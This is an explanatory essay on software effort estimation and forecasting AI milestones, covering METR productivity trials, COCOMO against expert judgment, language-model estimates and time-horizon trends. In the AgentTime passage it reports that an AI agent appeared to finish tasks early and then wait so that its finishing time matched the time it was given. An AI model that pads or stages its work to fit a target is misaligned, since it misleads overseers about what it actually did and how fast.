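The remedy for an underestimate depends on whether it comes from lying or wishful thinking. Better data can correct honest mistakes, but people who already know the true figure will change their estimate only if they have less to gain from the false one. When reading an AI forecast, it therefore helps to check whether the forecaster gains from an early date and loses little if it turns out wrong. A company raising money may be in that position, but an anonymous survey respondent usually is not.

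### Growing scope

Sometimes the estimate was reasonable for the original task, but the task grew, as in Grimstad and colleagues' example of a project with added functions. Customers request some additions, and developers make others without being asked. Jørgensen cites a 1974 observation that designers tend to "gold-plate" their parts of a system, improving them beyond what the customer expects, and that this tendency is stronger and harder to control in software than in hardware. An experienced project leader may know which team members gold-plate, but estimation formulas seldom account for it.

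Scope can also shrink to fit an estimate. Companies that hold developers accountable for the accuracy of their estimates tend to get more accurate ones, but Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen warn that this may happen because developers cut content or quality to match the estimate.

Growing scope can delay a loosely defined AI milestone, such as an "automated AI researcher", but not one defined by a fixed test score.

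### When people overestimate

In *From Origami to Software Development* (2012), Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen reviewed research on how well people predict how long work will take. Overall, the average error was about 20–30%, but overestimates were as common as underestimates. Estimates for small software tasks were unbiased or even pessimistic. They found the expected optimism only when they limited the software data to projects of at least 100 hours, which had a median overrun of about 20%.

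The students in the planning-fallacy experiments look much more optimistic than this, partly because the experiments measured time differently. Most studies in the review measured hours spent on a task, whereas Buehler and colleagues counted days until the task was finished, including days when the students did something else. Laboratory tasks also leave little room for unexpected trouble, and everyone who starts one finishes it.

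People also predict too much time when a low estimate would hurt them. Restaurant staff exaggerate waiting times to avoid angry customers, much as Cullum's developers learned to add a margin. In one experiment, participants could earn $2 for predicting their own time to within a minute and $4 for predicting it to within 30 seconds. They predicted longer times than people who were offered nothing, and they were less accurate. An AI forecaster who fears ridicule if a predicted date passes without the milestone may likewise prefer a late date.

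### Developers with AI tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether software developers could predict how much AI tools would speed them up. The researchers, from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, paid 16 developers $150 an hour to complete 246 tasks in large open-source projects that the developers had worked on for an average of five years. The tasks took two hours on average. Before each task, the developers predicted how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for it.

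The developers predicted that AI would reduce their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. After the study, they still believed that AI had reduced their time by 20%. They did each task only once, so they couldn't compare the same task with and without AI.

Outside experts did even worse. On average, 34 economists predicted a saving of 39% and 54 machine-learning experts predicted 38%. They weren't planning their own work, so the planning fallacy can't explain their error. They could consult earlier experiments, which had found that AI tools made programmers 21% to 56% faster. But those experiments used artificial tasks, such as writing a very basic web server, and the programmers hadn't worked with the code for long. Anyone who took the outside view using those experiments as the reference class would also have expected a large saving.

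The developers were better at judging tasks relative to each other. Their predicted and actual times correlated at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they predicted it would save the most time.

Becker and colleagues also considered whether developers took longer with AI because they did more work. Developers using AI wrote 47% more code for each hour they had expected a task to take, but the difference was not statistically significant. Those who noticed their tasks growing when they used AI slowed down less than the others, which is evidence against scope growth as the cause.

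The tools in this trial date from early 2025, so the slowdown may not reflect how AI affects developers now. METR (2026) published results in February from a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and covered more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The newly recruited developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

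METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason, and one avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The lower pay of $50 an hour may also have put people off. METR judged from conversations with participants that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but could not say by how much.

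The developers' predictions were again informative about individual tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a 6% speed-up overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

People still report far larger speedups from AI than experiments measure. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median answer was that AI made them three times as fast, which would mean 67% less time on a task. Asked about the value of their work instead, they gave median answers of 1.4 to 2 times as much. METR's own staff, many of whom knew about the 2025 trial, gave lower answers on value than any other group. Some of the gap between the survey and the experiments may be real, because the survey covered different people, later tools, and work that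 respondents had chosen partly because AI was good at it. But the developers in the 2025 trial had overestimated their time savings by about 40 percentage points. A forecaster who uses such reports to judge how much AI is speeding up AI research could also overestimate the speedup, and would then predict milestones too early.

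## Do formulas estimate software work better than experts?

Optimism, anchoring and pressure from managers all affect a person's judgment, so formulas look like an obvious way to improve estimates. By 2007, researchers had published 184 journal papers that introduced and tested such formulas, yet most software engineers still estimated by judgment. *Forecasting of Software Development Work Effort* (Jørgensen, 2007) examined whether this was irrational by reviewing the studies that had compared the two methods.

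Jørgensen distinguishes the methods by their final step. A parametric model uses a formula fitted to past data to turn inputs into an estimate, while in expert judgment a person chooses the final number by intuition, even if they first listed the activities or looked up similar projects.

### How a parametric model works

Most parametric models have the same basic form:

effort = a × size^b × adjustment factors

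Size is usually measured in lines of code or in function points, which count the functions the software will offer. The constant a converts size into effort, and the exponent b determines whether large projects need more effort per line than small ones. The adjustment factors account for things such as the programmers' skill.

The best-known example is COCOMO, the Constructive Cost Model. In 1976, a manager at TRW told the engineer Barry Boehm that he had just signed several proposals with software budgets of over $50 million. The figures were the consensus of the best available experts, but nobody could explain why the cost should be $50 million and not $30 million or $100 million. *Negative Results for Software Effort Estimation* (Menzies, Yang and colleagues, 2016) describes how Boehm and others then combined experts' views on what drives costs with records of finished projects. Boehm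 published COCOMO in 1981 with data on 63 projects. A revised version, COCOMO II, followed in 2000 with data on 161 projects.

Mathew, Menzies and Hihn (2016), in *Impacts of Bad ESP (Early Size Predictions) on Software Effort Estimation*, give the COCOMO II formula with its default constants:

effort = 2.94 × M × KLOC^(0.91 + 0.01 × S)

KLOC is the size in thousands of lines of code, and effort is in person-months of 152 hours. M is the product of 17 effort multipliers, each of which equals 1 when rated nominal (average). S is the sum of five scale factors. Their nominal values are 3.72 for how familiar this kind of software is, 3.04 for flexibility, 4.24 for how far the team has settled the design and its risks, 3.29 for how well the team works together, and 4.68 for the maturity of the organization's methods. S is then 18.97, and the exponent is 0.91 + 0.01 × 18.97, or about 1.10.

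A nominal project of 100,000 lines therefore needs 2.94 × 100^1.0997, or about 465 person-months. Because the exponent is slightly above 1, doubling the size raises the effort by about 114%. The multipliers can matter as much as size. The estimate drops to about 350 person-months if the programmers are among the best 10% and rises to about 620 if they are among the worst 15%.

Nobody knows the number of lines until the team has written them. If the estimator guesses 80,000 lines for the same project, the formula gives about 364 person-months. If the software then needs 100,000 lines, the project will overrun that estimate by 28%, even if everything else in the formula is right. Shape of Code's *What is known about software effort estimation in 2024* (2024) calls guesses of line counts very inaccurate and adds that different developers write different numbers of lines for the same function.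 It also criticizes COCOMO for fitting a tiny dataset too closely.

Mathew and colleagues argue that bad size guesses do little harm. They simulated size errors of up to 100% and found no statistically significant increase in the error of the effort estimates. This is compatible with the arithmetic above. The other ratings can change the estimate much more than the size guess can, so the formula's errors are already large when the size is correct. The result is reassuring about line counts but not about the formula as a whole, because people also have to judge many of the other ratings.

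### Sixteen comparisons

Jørgensen found sixteen usable studies. The experts were more accurate on average in ten of them, and the models in six. Six of the sixteen were field studies, which used estimates from actual projects. The experts were more accurate in three of these and the models in the other three, without large differences.

Twelve of the studies reported the mean absolute percentage error, which is the average gap between estimate and outcome as a percentage of the outcome. When Jørgensen weighted these studies by their number of observations, the error was 99% for experts and 107% for models. A few laboratory studies raised both figures, and without the worst of them the error was 78% for both experts and models. In field settings, a typical error is 30–40%. The table lists results from seven of the reviewed studies, with two figures where researchers tested two models.

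| Work estimated | Experts' mean error | Models' mean error |
|---|---|---|
| 26 projects at one company | 20% | 10% |
| 18 projects in another field study | 18% | 7% |
| One student project, carried out by seven teams | 16% | 19% |
| 140 maintenance projects at one company | 57% | 40% and 71% |
| 145 maintenance projects at one company | 25% | 44% |
| 48 finished projects, estimated by 68 professionals | 243% | 127% and 154% |
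| 10 finished projects, estimated by five professionals | 32% to 1,107% | 107% and 758% |

Accuracy often varies more within each method than between the two. In the study with five professionals, everyone worked from a list of 37 project attributes, including the true number of lines of code. The best expert, who reasoned from similar past projects, had a mean error of 32%. The worst, whose background was in military software, had an error of 1,107%. Among the formulas, COCOMO did far worse than a model based on function points.

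Jørgensen could compare the best expert with the best model in only two studies. In both, the best expert was more accurate than the best model, and the worst expert was less accurate than every model. The best model was more accurate than the average expert in seven of the eight studies that compared them. A company would therefore do well to use its best expert, or failing that the best model, but it has to identify them before the project starts.

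Track records help a little in choosing an expert. Among twenty experienced professionals, the correlation between accuracy on past and future programming tasks was 0.40. Comparing two people's past errors would have correctly identified the more optimistic one 68% of the time. Researchers who looked for rules to choose the best estimation method for a given task found none.

Some features of the studies favored the models. Researchers often gave the models the true size of the finished software, which no estimator knows at the start. In eight studies, the people testing a model had also built it, though the experts still did better in five of those.

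Other features favored the experts. People who believe in their own estimate may work harder to meet it, or cut the work to fit, which makes the estimate look more accurate than it was. When researchers apply a formula to finished projects, its estimate can't affect the outcome.

The two methods also overlap in practice. At the company with 26 projects, a specialist team used a function-point model with a mean error of only 10%. When Jørgensen applied the same method exactly as the textbooks prescribe, the error was 58%. The team had probably added a good deal of its own judgment, so its accuracy may have come from combining the two methods.

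Companies may also give the experts the harder projects. In the field study of 18 projects, estimators never used the model when they had no experience with similar work. Counting only projects where the estimator had such experience, the experts' error was 10% rather than 18%, close to the model's 7%.

### When the experts did better

Experts tended to do better against models that had not been calibrated, i.e., adjusted to the organization using them. General-purpose models with standard settings did worse than the average expert in four studies and better in one, with mixed results in another. Models derived from an organization's own projects, or very similar ones, did worse in two studies and better in four, with mixed results in three. The link between calibration and performance against experts is weak, but it makes sense because a company's productivity may differ from that of the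 projects used to build a model. The constant 2.94 in COCOMO II, for example, reflects the average productivity of the projects behind the formula.

Experts also did better when they had information the model lacked. Their mean error was 157% in studies that gave them only the model's inputs, and 36% in studies where they knew more about the project. Part of that gap probably comes from the tasks, because the studies with restricted information took place in laboratories and used unfamiliar formats.

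Experts also did better in three of the four studies where they and the models had the same information, so extra information can't be their only advantage. But these three studies are not fully independent, because two of them used the same uncalibrated models, and the second of those tested only the expert who had done best in the first.

In four studies that combined judgment with models, the combined estimates were about as accurate as the best single method. In one, researchers averaged the estimates of project managers and two models for 26 tasks. The averages were off by a total of 214 hours, compared with 241 for the better model and 296 for the managers. On another set of tasks, the average and the better model were about equally accurate. Averaging helped because the methods tended to make errors on different tasks. It also meant the company didn't have to know in advance which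 method would be most accurate.

In another study, 68 professionals had a mean error of 243% when they estimated on their own. Their error fell to 126% after they saw estimates from a model with an error of 154%, and to 136% after they saw estimates from a model with an error of 127%. The professionals did not believe that combining the two kinds of estimate helped.

### Why formulas win more easily in other fields

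Jørgensen reports that researchers outside software engineering were surprised that the models had not done better than experts. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas, and found that the formulas usually did better. By 1986 there were nearly 90 such studies, on subjects ranging from football results to liver disease, and Meehl could find barely half a dozen that even weakly favored the clinician. A larger analysis in 2000 also found that formulas did as well as clinicians or better in a wide range of circumstances.

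Meehl and two colleagues gave two main reasons for this. A formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs, but an expert may not. A formula also weights each input by how well it has predicted past outcomes, whereas experts find it hard to tell useful inputs from useless ones, partly because they get poor feedback. Both reasons should apply to software. Shape of Code reports that developers' estimates do not become more accurate with practice, and that in many task datasets only about 68% of estimates are within a factor of two of the actual figure.

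But a formula also needs a stable relationship to describe. Jørgensen argues that relationships in human biology are likely to be more stable than those in software, where tools, methods and products change frequently. One analysis of twelve software datasets found that the relationship between size and effort varied considerably between them. Many of the datasets are also small, so a formula with many inputs can fit chance patterns in the sample.

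Meehl and his colleagues also considered a comparison fair only if the expert and the formula used the same data. Software experts usually have more data than the formula. They have read the requirements and met the customer, and they know who will do the work. For example, they may know that the project leader and the best programmer are in a serious conflict that will probably slow the project down. A formula can account for the conflict only if somebody first judges how much difference it will make.

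Such knowledge doesn't always help, because irrelevant details can distort a judgment as easily as relevant ones can improve it. Some forecasting studies found that irrelevant details gave formulas an advantage over experts.

### Boehm's case for models

In a 2009 debate, *Software Development Effort Estimation*, Jørgensen and Boehm deliberately took opposite sides, although both preferred to combine the methods. Boehm, arguing for formulas, did not consider ten studies out of sixteen conclusive, and he doubted that the experts in them were typical. He also pointed out that most companies already estimated by judgment and most projects still missed their estimates.

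He also argued that many of the tests had been unfair to the models. Organizations count lines of code, working hours and project phases differently, and he had seen data for one evaluation of COCOMO that differed by a factor of three from data that followed COCOMO's definitions. Several evaluations had also tested only Basic COCOMO, which uses little besides size. Basic COCOMO's estimates were within a factor of 1.3 of the outcome for 29% of the 63 original projects. Intermediate COCOMO, which adds 15 ratings of the product, the people and the working conditions, came that close for 78%.

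The improvement shows that size alone is a poor predictor, but it probably exaggerates how well the fuller model would do on new projects. Boehm built the model from those same 63 projects, and 15 extra ratings give a formula a lot of freedom to fit 63 cases. Jørgensen replied that simple models usually predict as well as advanced ones, which are more likely to fit old or unrepresentative data too closely.

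Boehm's strongest argument is that a manager can talk an expert into a lower estimate, but can lower a model's estimate only by changing a recorded input, such as the size of the software or the rating of the programmers. Jørgensen objected that the inputs are themselves judgments, which people can also skew under pressure. In the COCOMO II example, rating average programmers as being in the top 10% would cut the estimate by more than 100 person-months, so the record is a safeguard only if somebody checks the ratings.

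Boehm also valued models for showing quickly how an estimate would change under different assumptions. He and his colleagues asked 44 acquisition managers and cost specialists to compare the usefulness of models and human judgment. The respondents rated models higher for preparing cost proposals, and human judgment higher for deciding whether to build software or buy it. The survey measured opinions of usefulness, not accuracy, and many respondents estimated costs for a living. Jørgensen said he had seen no empirical evidence that analyzing alternatives with a model was useful.

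### Newer formulas

Menzies and colleagues compared COCOMO II with several more sophisticated methods, including decision trees and methods that search for similar past projects. On four datasets of projects from between 1970 and 2010, none of these methods did better than COCOMO II, and estimates from lines of code alone did worse. The researchers concluded that how an organization collects its data matters more than which estimation method it uses.

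Boehm was one of the researchers, and one of the datasets contained the projects behind the original COCOMO. The test also covered only projects with ratings in COCOMO's format. It is still good evidence that decades of more complex formulas had added little, but it included no human estimates, so it doesn't change the comparison between formulas and experts.

Menzies and colleagues call it a myth that nobody uses parametric models, and report that NASA routinely checks software estimates with one, COCOMO. Moløkken and Jørgensen had found that expert judgment was the most common method in surveys. Both can be right, because parametric models are especially common in aerospace and US government agencies.

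### Estimates by language models

Language models don't fit neatly into either of Jørgensen's categories. They are software fitted to data, but unlike with COCOMO, nobody can inspect the calculation behind an estimate. Language models can also read the written requirements, which a conventional formula can't.

*Agile Story Point Estimation with Large Language Models* (Shetty, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four language models estimate story points in 16 software projects. Story points are a relative measure of effort that teams assign to planned work. Without any examples from a project, the best two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2, produced estimates that correlated with the teams' own at 0.38 and 0.37. The best earlier machine-learning model reached 0.33 after training on 80% of each project's data. With five examples that covered the project's range of story points,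 DeepSeek reached 0.45. These correlations measure only agreement with the developers' estimates, which may themselves be wrong.

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) compares time estimates with recorded working times for 1,000 tasks from open-source projects. The developers' own estimates had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the actual times. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates reached 0.44, although it was given only each task's title and description, while the developers knew the code and the history of similar tasks. The gap was wider on a logarithmic scale, which also reflects how much longer one task takes than another. The correlation was 0.67 for the developers and 0.46 for Claude, because Claude's estimates were too high for short tasks and too low for long ones. Cognition's *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026)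 reports a logarithmic correlation of 0.74 for a specially tuned system, but that score isn't directly comparable because the system estimates how many hours of engineering the company's own AI agent has delivered in a session.

Language models can also be as sensitive to wording as people are. In *Impact of Request Formats on Effort Estimation*, Çalikli and Alhamed repeated an earlier experiment with software professionals. When the professionals were asked how much effort a project would take, their median answer was 220 hours. When they were first asked how much of it could be finished in a week, the median was 85 hours. They also asked three language models both kinds of question about 88 sets of software requirements. Asking first about a week's work lowered GPT-4's median from 4,000 hours to 150, Llama 3.1's from 2,850 to 150, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 1,000 to 135. Telling GPT-4 that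 it was the developer instead of the project manager also lowered its median answer to the direct question, from 4,000 hours to 800.

These models are now old, and the experiment can't show which answers were more accurate because it had no record of actual effort. But an estimator that changes its answer this much lacks the consistency that helped Meehl's formulas. Smaller changes in wording affect the answers less. When Anthropic varied its description of the worker whose time Claude had to estimate, the answers still correlated at about 0.9. A language model may therefore be more reliable for ranking tasks by length than for estimating the hours each one takes.

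AI agents usually overestimate how long their own work will take, which is the opposite of the planning fallacy. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found that language models overestimated the duration of their own tasks by a factor of four to seven, often predicting minutes for work that took seconds. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested newer agents on 222 tasks, including programming and research. Forecasts were too high 83% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol, 66% for GPT-6 Astra and 63% for Claude Fable 5.1. Typical errors ranged from a factor of 2.6 for Fable to 3.8 for Sol.

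Sol's forecasts were too high by a factor of about three for both short and long tasks. Dividing them by three would remove most of the bias, though not the scatter. The same kind of calibration improves parametric models, and it requires only a record of past forecasts and outcomes.

The agents can also make a time estimate come true. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told Astra how long to work, it typically finished within a factor of 1.2 of that time, whereas its forecasts had been off by a factor of 2.9. In 14 of the 158 runs they could classify, Astra appeared to finish early and then waited. Jørgensen's concern about experts who work to their own estimates applies here too, because a finishing time close to the plan doesn't prove that anyone predicted the work correctly.

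### Choosing between them

A formula is most useful when an organization has calibrated it on its own projects, when the experts know little that the formula leaves out, and when there is strong pressure towards optimism. Its main benefit may be preventing very large errors. At the company with 26 projects, every error above 30% came from expert judgment. In a Dutch survey, none of the 21 very large projects at organizations that used models overran by more than 100%, compared with 9.5% at organizations that relied more on judgment. The survey result is weak evidence, because even if the true rate at organizations that used models were also 9.5%, there would be about a one-in-eight chance that none of the 21 projects overran by that much.

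An expert is better when the only available formula comes from other organizations, or when the expert has done very similar work and knows the people involved. Jørgensen later advised combining expert estimates with simple models tailored to local conditions when both are available, according to AcaWiki's *What we do and don't know about software development effort estimation*.

Which method works better also depends on how fast conditions are changing. Jørgensen cites a 1991 forecasting study in which models did better than judgment in stable periods but worse in unstable situations. Boehm once expected that organizations could become nearly perfect estimators by comparing their estimates with outcomes and recalibrating. By 2009 he no longer did, because the software field "continues to reinvent and rebaseline itself too rapidly". A formula for predicting when AI will reach milestones would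 have the same problem if the pace of progress changed after the formula was fitted.

AI tools may also change the relationship between code size and effort that COCOMO depends on. A formula fitted to projects from before 2000 can't account for this change. Experts can adjust for it only if they judge the tools' effect correctly, and the developers in Becker and colleagues' trial did not.

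## How do formulas and experts forecast AI milestones?

People also use both formulas and expert judgment to forecast AI milestones. Jørgensen's distinction still applies, because either a formula or a person sets the final number. But while COCOMO estimates an amount of work, most AI formulas extrapolate a measured rate of progress to estimate the date when AI will reach a chosen level.

### Forecasting from computing power

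The best-known early formula comes from a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" AI system, one that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She then projected when a developer could afford that much computation, using trends in the price of computing, the efficiency of training methods and developers' spending.

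Cotra based the required amount of computation on comparisons with biology. The estimates ranged from the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, roughly 10^24 operations, to the computation all animal brains performed over the course of evolution, around 10^41. Other comparisons fell in between, and she weighted them by her own judgment. Her median date was about 2050.

Cotra's forecast depends heavily on the amount of computation required, just as a COCOMO estimate depends heavily on the number of lines of code, and nobody knows either number in advance. Boehm and his colleagues could calibrate their model on finished projects, but Cotra had no finished transformative AI system to calibrate hers on. Many later forecasters have instead started from what AI systems can already do.

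### How METR measures a time horizon

The most widely used measure of this kind is METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed as a way to track AI progress. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

The measurement starts with a set of tasks, which METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded from 170 to 228. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has clear success criteria that a computer can check.

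METR then needs to know how long each task takes a person. It pays skilled professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the tasks as quickly as possible. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time somebody took while checking that the task worked.

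Next, METR runs the AI system six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the system's 50% horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of four hours and b is 1. Its chance of success on a one-hour task is 1 / (1 + 1/4), or 80%, so its 80% horizon is one hour.

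A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the system works. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies among four-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

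Finally, METR plots the horizons of leading systems against their release dates. On a logarithmic scale, the points lie close to a straight line, which means the horizon doubles at regular intervals. For systems released since 2019, the doubling time is 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months.

### From a trend to a date

To turn the trend into a forecast, we choose a target horizon and count the doublings needed to reach it. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November 2025, had a horizon of a little over five hours. Suppose the milestone is a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. That is about 33 times as long, or about five doublings. At seven months per doubling, the forecast is October 2028, 35 months after the release. At four months per doubling, it is July 2027, 20 months after the release.

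METR's own figures vary even more. The table applies three of METR's doubling times to the same example, without first rounding them to whole months.

| Systems included in the trend | Doubling time | Time from 5 to 167 hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released since 2019 | 196 days | 33 months | August 2028 |
| Released since 2023 | 131 days | 22 months | September 2027 |
| Released since 2024 | 89 days | 15 months | February 2027 |

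The choice of starting year alone moves the date by a year and a half, and the forecaster has to make that choice by judgment. One reason to prefer the recent trend is that the pace of progress seems to have changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports that progress on several measures of capability sped up around 2024, when companies began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Companies train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many solutions and learns from those that succeed. This works best where a computer can check the answer, so Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

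The LessWrong post *METR time horizons* puts the recent pace at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing and developers can no longer expand it so quickly.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes making this choice. In January 2026, the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She suspected that growth had sped up, so she raised her median to 24 hours, which she considered much too low by March. She based most of her forecast on the trend but chose the final number herself, so it was expert judgment by Jørgensen's definition.

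Even with the same starting year, the doubling time depends on the tasks. When METR moved from version 1.0 to 1.1 of its task suite, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. The new time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 were 35% and 57% lower, while GPT-5's was 55% higher. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. In the example, this revision alone would bring the forecast forward by almost six months.

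### The human times behind the trend

The time-horizon trend still depends partly on software estimation, because its scale is made of software task times and people estimated many of the longest ones. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks of at least eight hours. METR had measured human times for only five of them and used estimates for the other 26. In version 1.0, it had measured six of 14. The measured share of long tasks therefore fell from 43% to 16% just as AI systems were reaching that range.

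METR's release doesn't compare estimated with measured times for the long tasks, and five measured tasks would be too few to support much of a conclusion. Evidence from software records is mixed on whether any error would be an overestimate or an underestimate. Developers at Cullum's company overestimated their longest tasks, whereas whole projects usually take longer than planned.

The measured times have problems too. METR thinks they are probably longer than an expert would need in an ordinary job, because its contractors know the task less well than someone who does such work every day. But leaving out failed attempts can make hard tasks look shorter than they are, since the people who would have taken longest often don't finish. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), a follow-up covering other kinds of work, adjusts task lengths for human success rates where data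 were available.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates how much such problems matter. Accounting for failed attempts lengthened horizons by 28–47%. If the human times were systematically off by as much as people typically differ from one another, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Random errors also flatten the fitted curve by blurring the relationship between task length and success. For a system that passes most of the tasks, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which makes the horizon look longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests, using one approach, that correcting this would reduce the 50% horizons of leading systems by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from 0% to 60%.

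We can convert these errors into months by counting doublings. In the table, we assume that the correction changes the starting horizon but not the doubling time, and we cover doubling times from four to seven months.

| Correction | Effect on the 50% horizon | Effect on the forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| Including failed human attempts | 28–47% longer | 1–4 months earlier |
| Removing random error in task lengths | About 30% shorter | 2–4 months later |
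| Systematic error as large as the spread between people | 2.3 times as long or as short | 5–8 months earlier or later |

These shifts are modest compared with the effect of the starting year. Because growth is exponential, even a tenfold error in all the human times amounts to only 3.3 doublings, which would shift the forecast by 13 to 23 months.

An error that grows or shrinks with task length is more serious because it changes the doubling time. In the records that Jones and Nichols studied, actual time rose in proportion to the estimate raised to the power 0.85. If the same were true of METR's tasks, a horizon that doubled in estimated hours would rise by only 80% in actual hours. A doubling time of four months would become 4.7 months, and the 20-month forecast would become nearly 24 months. Since METR relies on estimates mostly for its longest tasks, such an error would mainly affect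 the newest systems, and could make progress seem to speed up when it hadn't.

ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but couldn't test for one bias with the available data. If the more skilled contractors attempted the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and horizons have grown faster than METR estimated.

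Equal ratios of human time also may not be equal steps in difficulty for an AI system. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly increased between two and 30 minutes, but rose almost linearly elsewhere. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of under four minutes, so a trend that starts there includes the easy stretch, which may explain some of the rapid growth since then. A forecaster who extends the trend beyond five hours can't count on another such stretch.

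There are also few tasks left that are hard enough to test the newest models. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress even at four months per doubling. Cotra notes that the system solved 14 of the 19 longest software engineering tasks at least some of the time. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called for much longer tasks, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

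METR published new results on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes tasks METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The longer tasks extend the range METR can measure, but paying several people to spend weeks on each one would be expensive, so the human completion times for the longest tasks will probably still be estimates.

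### Combined capability indices

Another approach is to combine many tests into a single index. Most tests are useful for only a short time, because early systems score close to zero and later ones close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 tests together, using 1,324 scores from 179 systems. Their formula is

score = σ(a × (C − D))

C is the system's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the score rises with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. Two systems that never took the same test can be compared as long as other systems' scores link their tests.

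The capability of the leading systems rose by about 0.55 units a year, which is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Since such units mean little to most readers, Ho and colleagues converted them into METR's time horizons, using systems that had both measurements:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The conversion explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. It also ties the index back to software task times and any errors in them. Small differences in the index become large ones in the horizon. The ten best systems were within about 0.2 units of each other on the index, which corresponds to a factor of two in the horizon. Ho and colleagues describe the trend as a doubling about every five months, but the formula gives about four months.

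The index assumes that a single number can describe a system's ability. That works well on most tests, but Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one involving images. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes the more basic objection that no measure of AI capability has equal units, whereas one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. Without equal units, a straight line on the chart doesn't show that capability is growing steadily. A forecaster can still use the line to predict future values of the index, but has to judge separately what a system with a given value will be able to do.

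### The AI Futures Project's model

Simple extrapolation assumes that progress will continue at its past rate. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the AI 2027 scenario, published a model that tries to represent what drives that rate. In the model, computing power and research labor produce better AI systems, which then do some of the research and speed up further progress.

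The model has three stages. In the first, AI systems become able to do all the coding at an AI company, and the model uses METR's time-horizon trend to forecast when this will happen. In the second, they also match the best human researchers at choosing which experiments to run. In the third, these systems make progress towards AI far more capable than people. Besides the doubling time, users have to set the horizon at which a system could replace human programmers, the value of additional computing power compared with additional labor, and whether each doubling will be easier or harder than the one before.

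The last of these settings can change the result greatly. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. Five doublings then take about 16 months instead of 20, and all further doublings fit within 40 months of the start, when the horizon becomes infinite. An infinite horizon can make sense, because a system that could handle work of any length would have no finite horizon. But a few years of data can't reliably distinguish such a curve from an ordinary exponential one.

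The AI Futures model is closer to Intermediate COCOMO, with its 15 ratings, than to a formula that uses size alone. But nobody has yet completed the later stages it models, so its settings for those stages come mostly from judgment. Jørgensen points out that simple models usually predict as well as complex ones, which is a reason for caution about this one. A METR researcher has published a simplified version.

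### The required level, and the gap between tests and jobs

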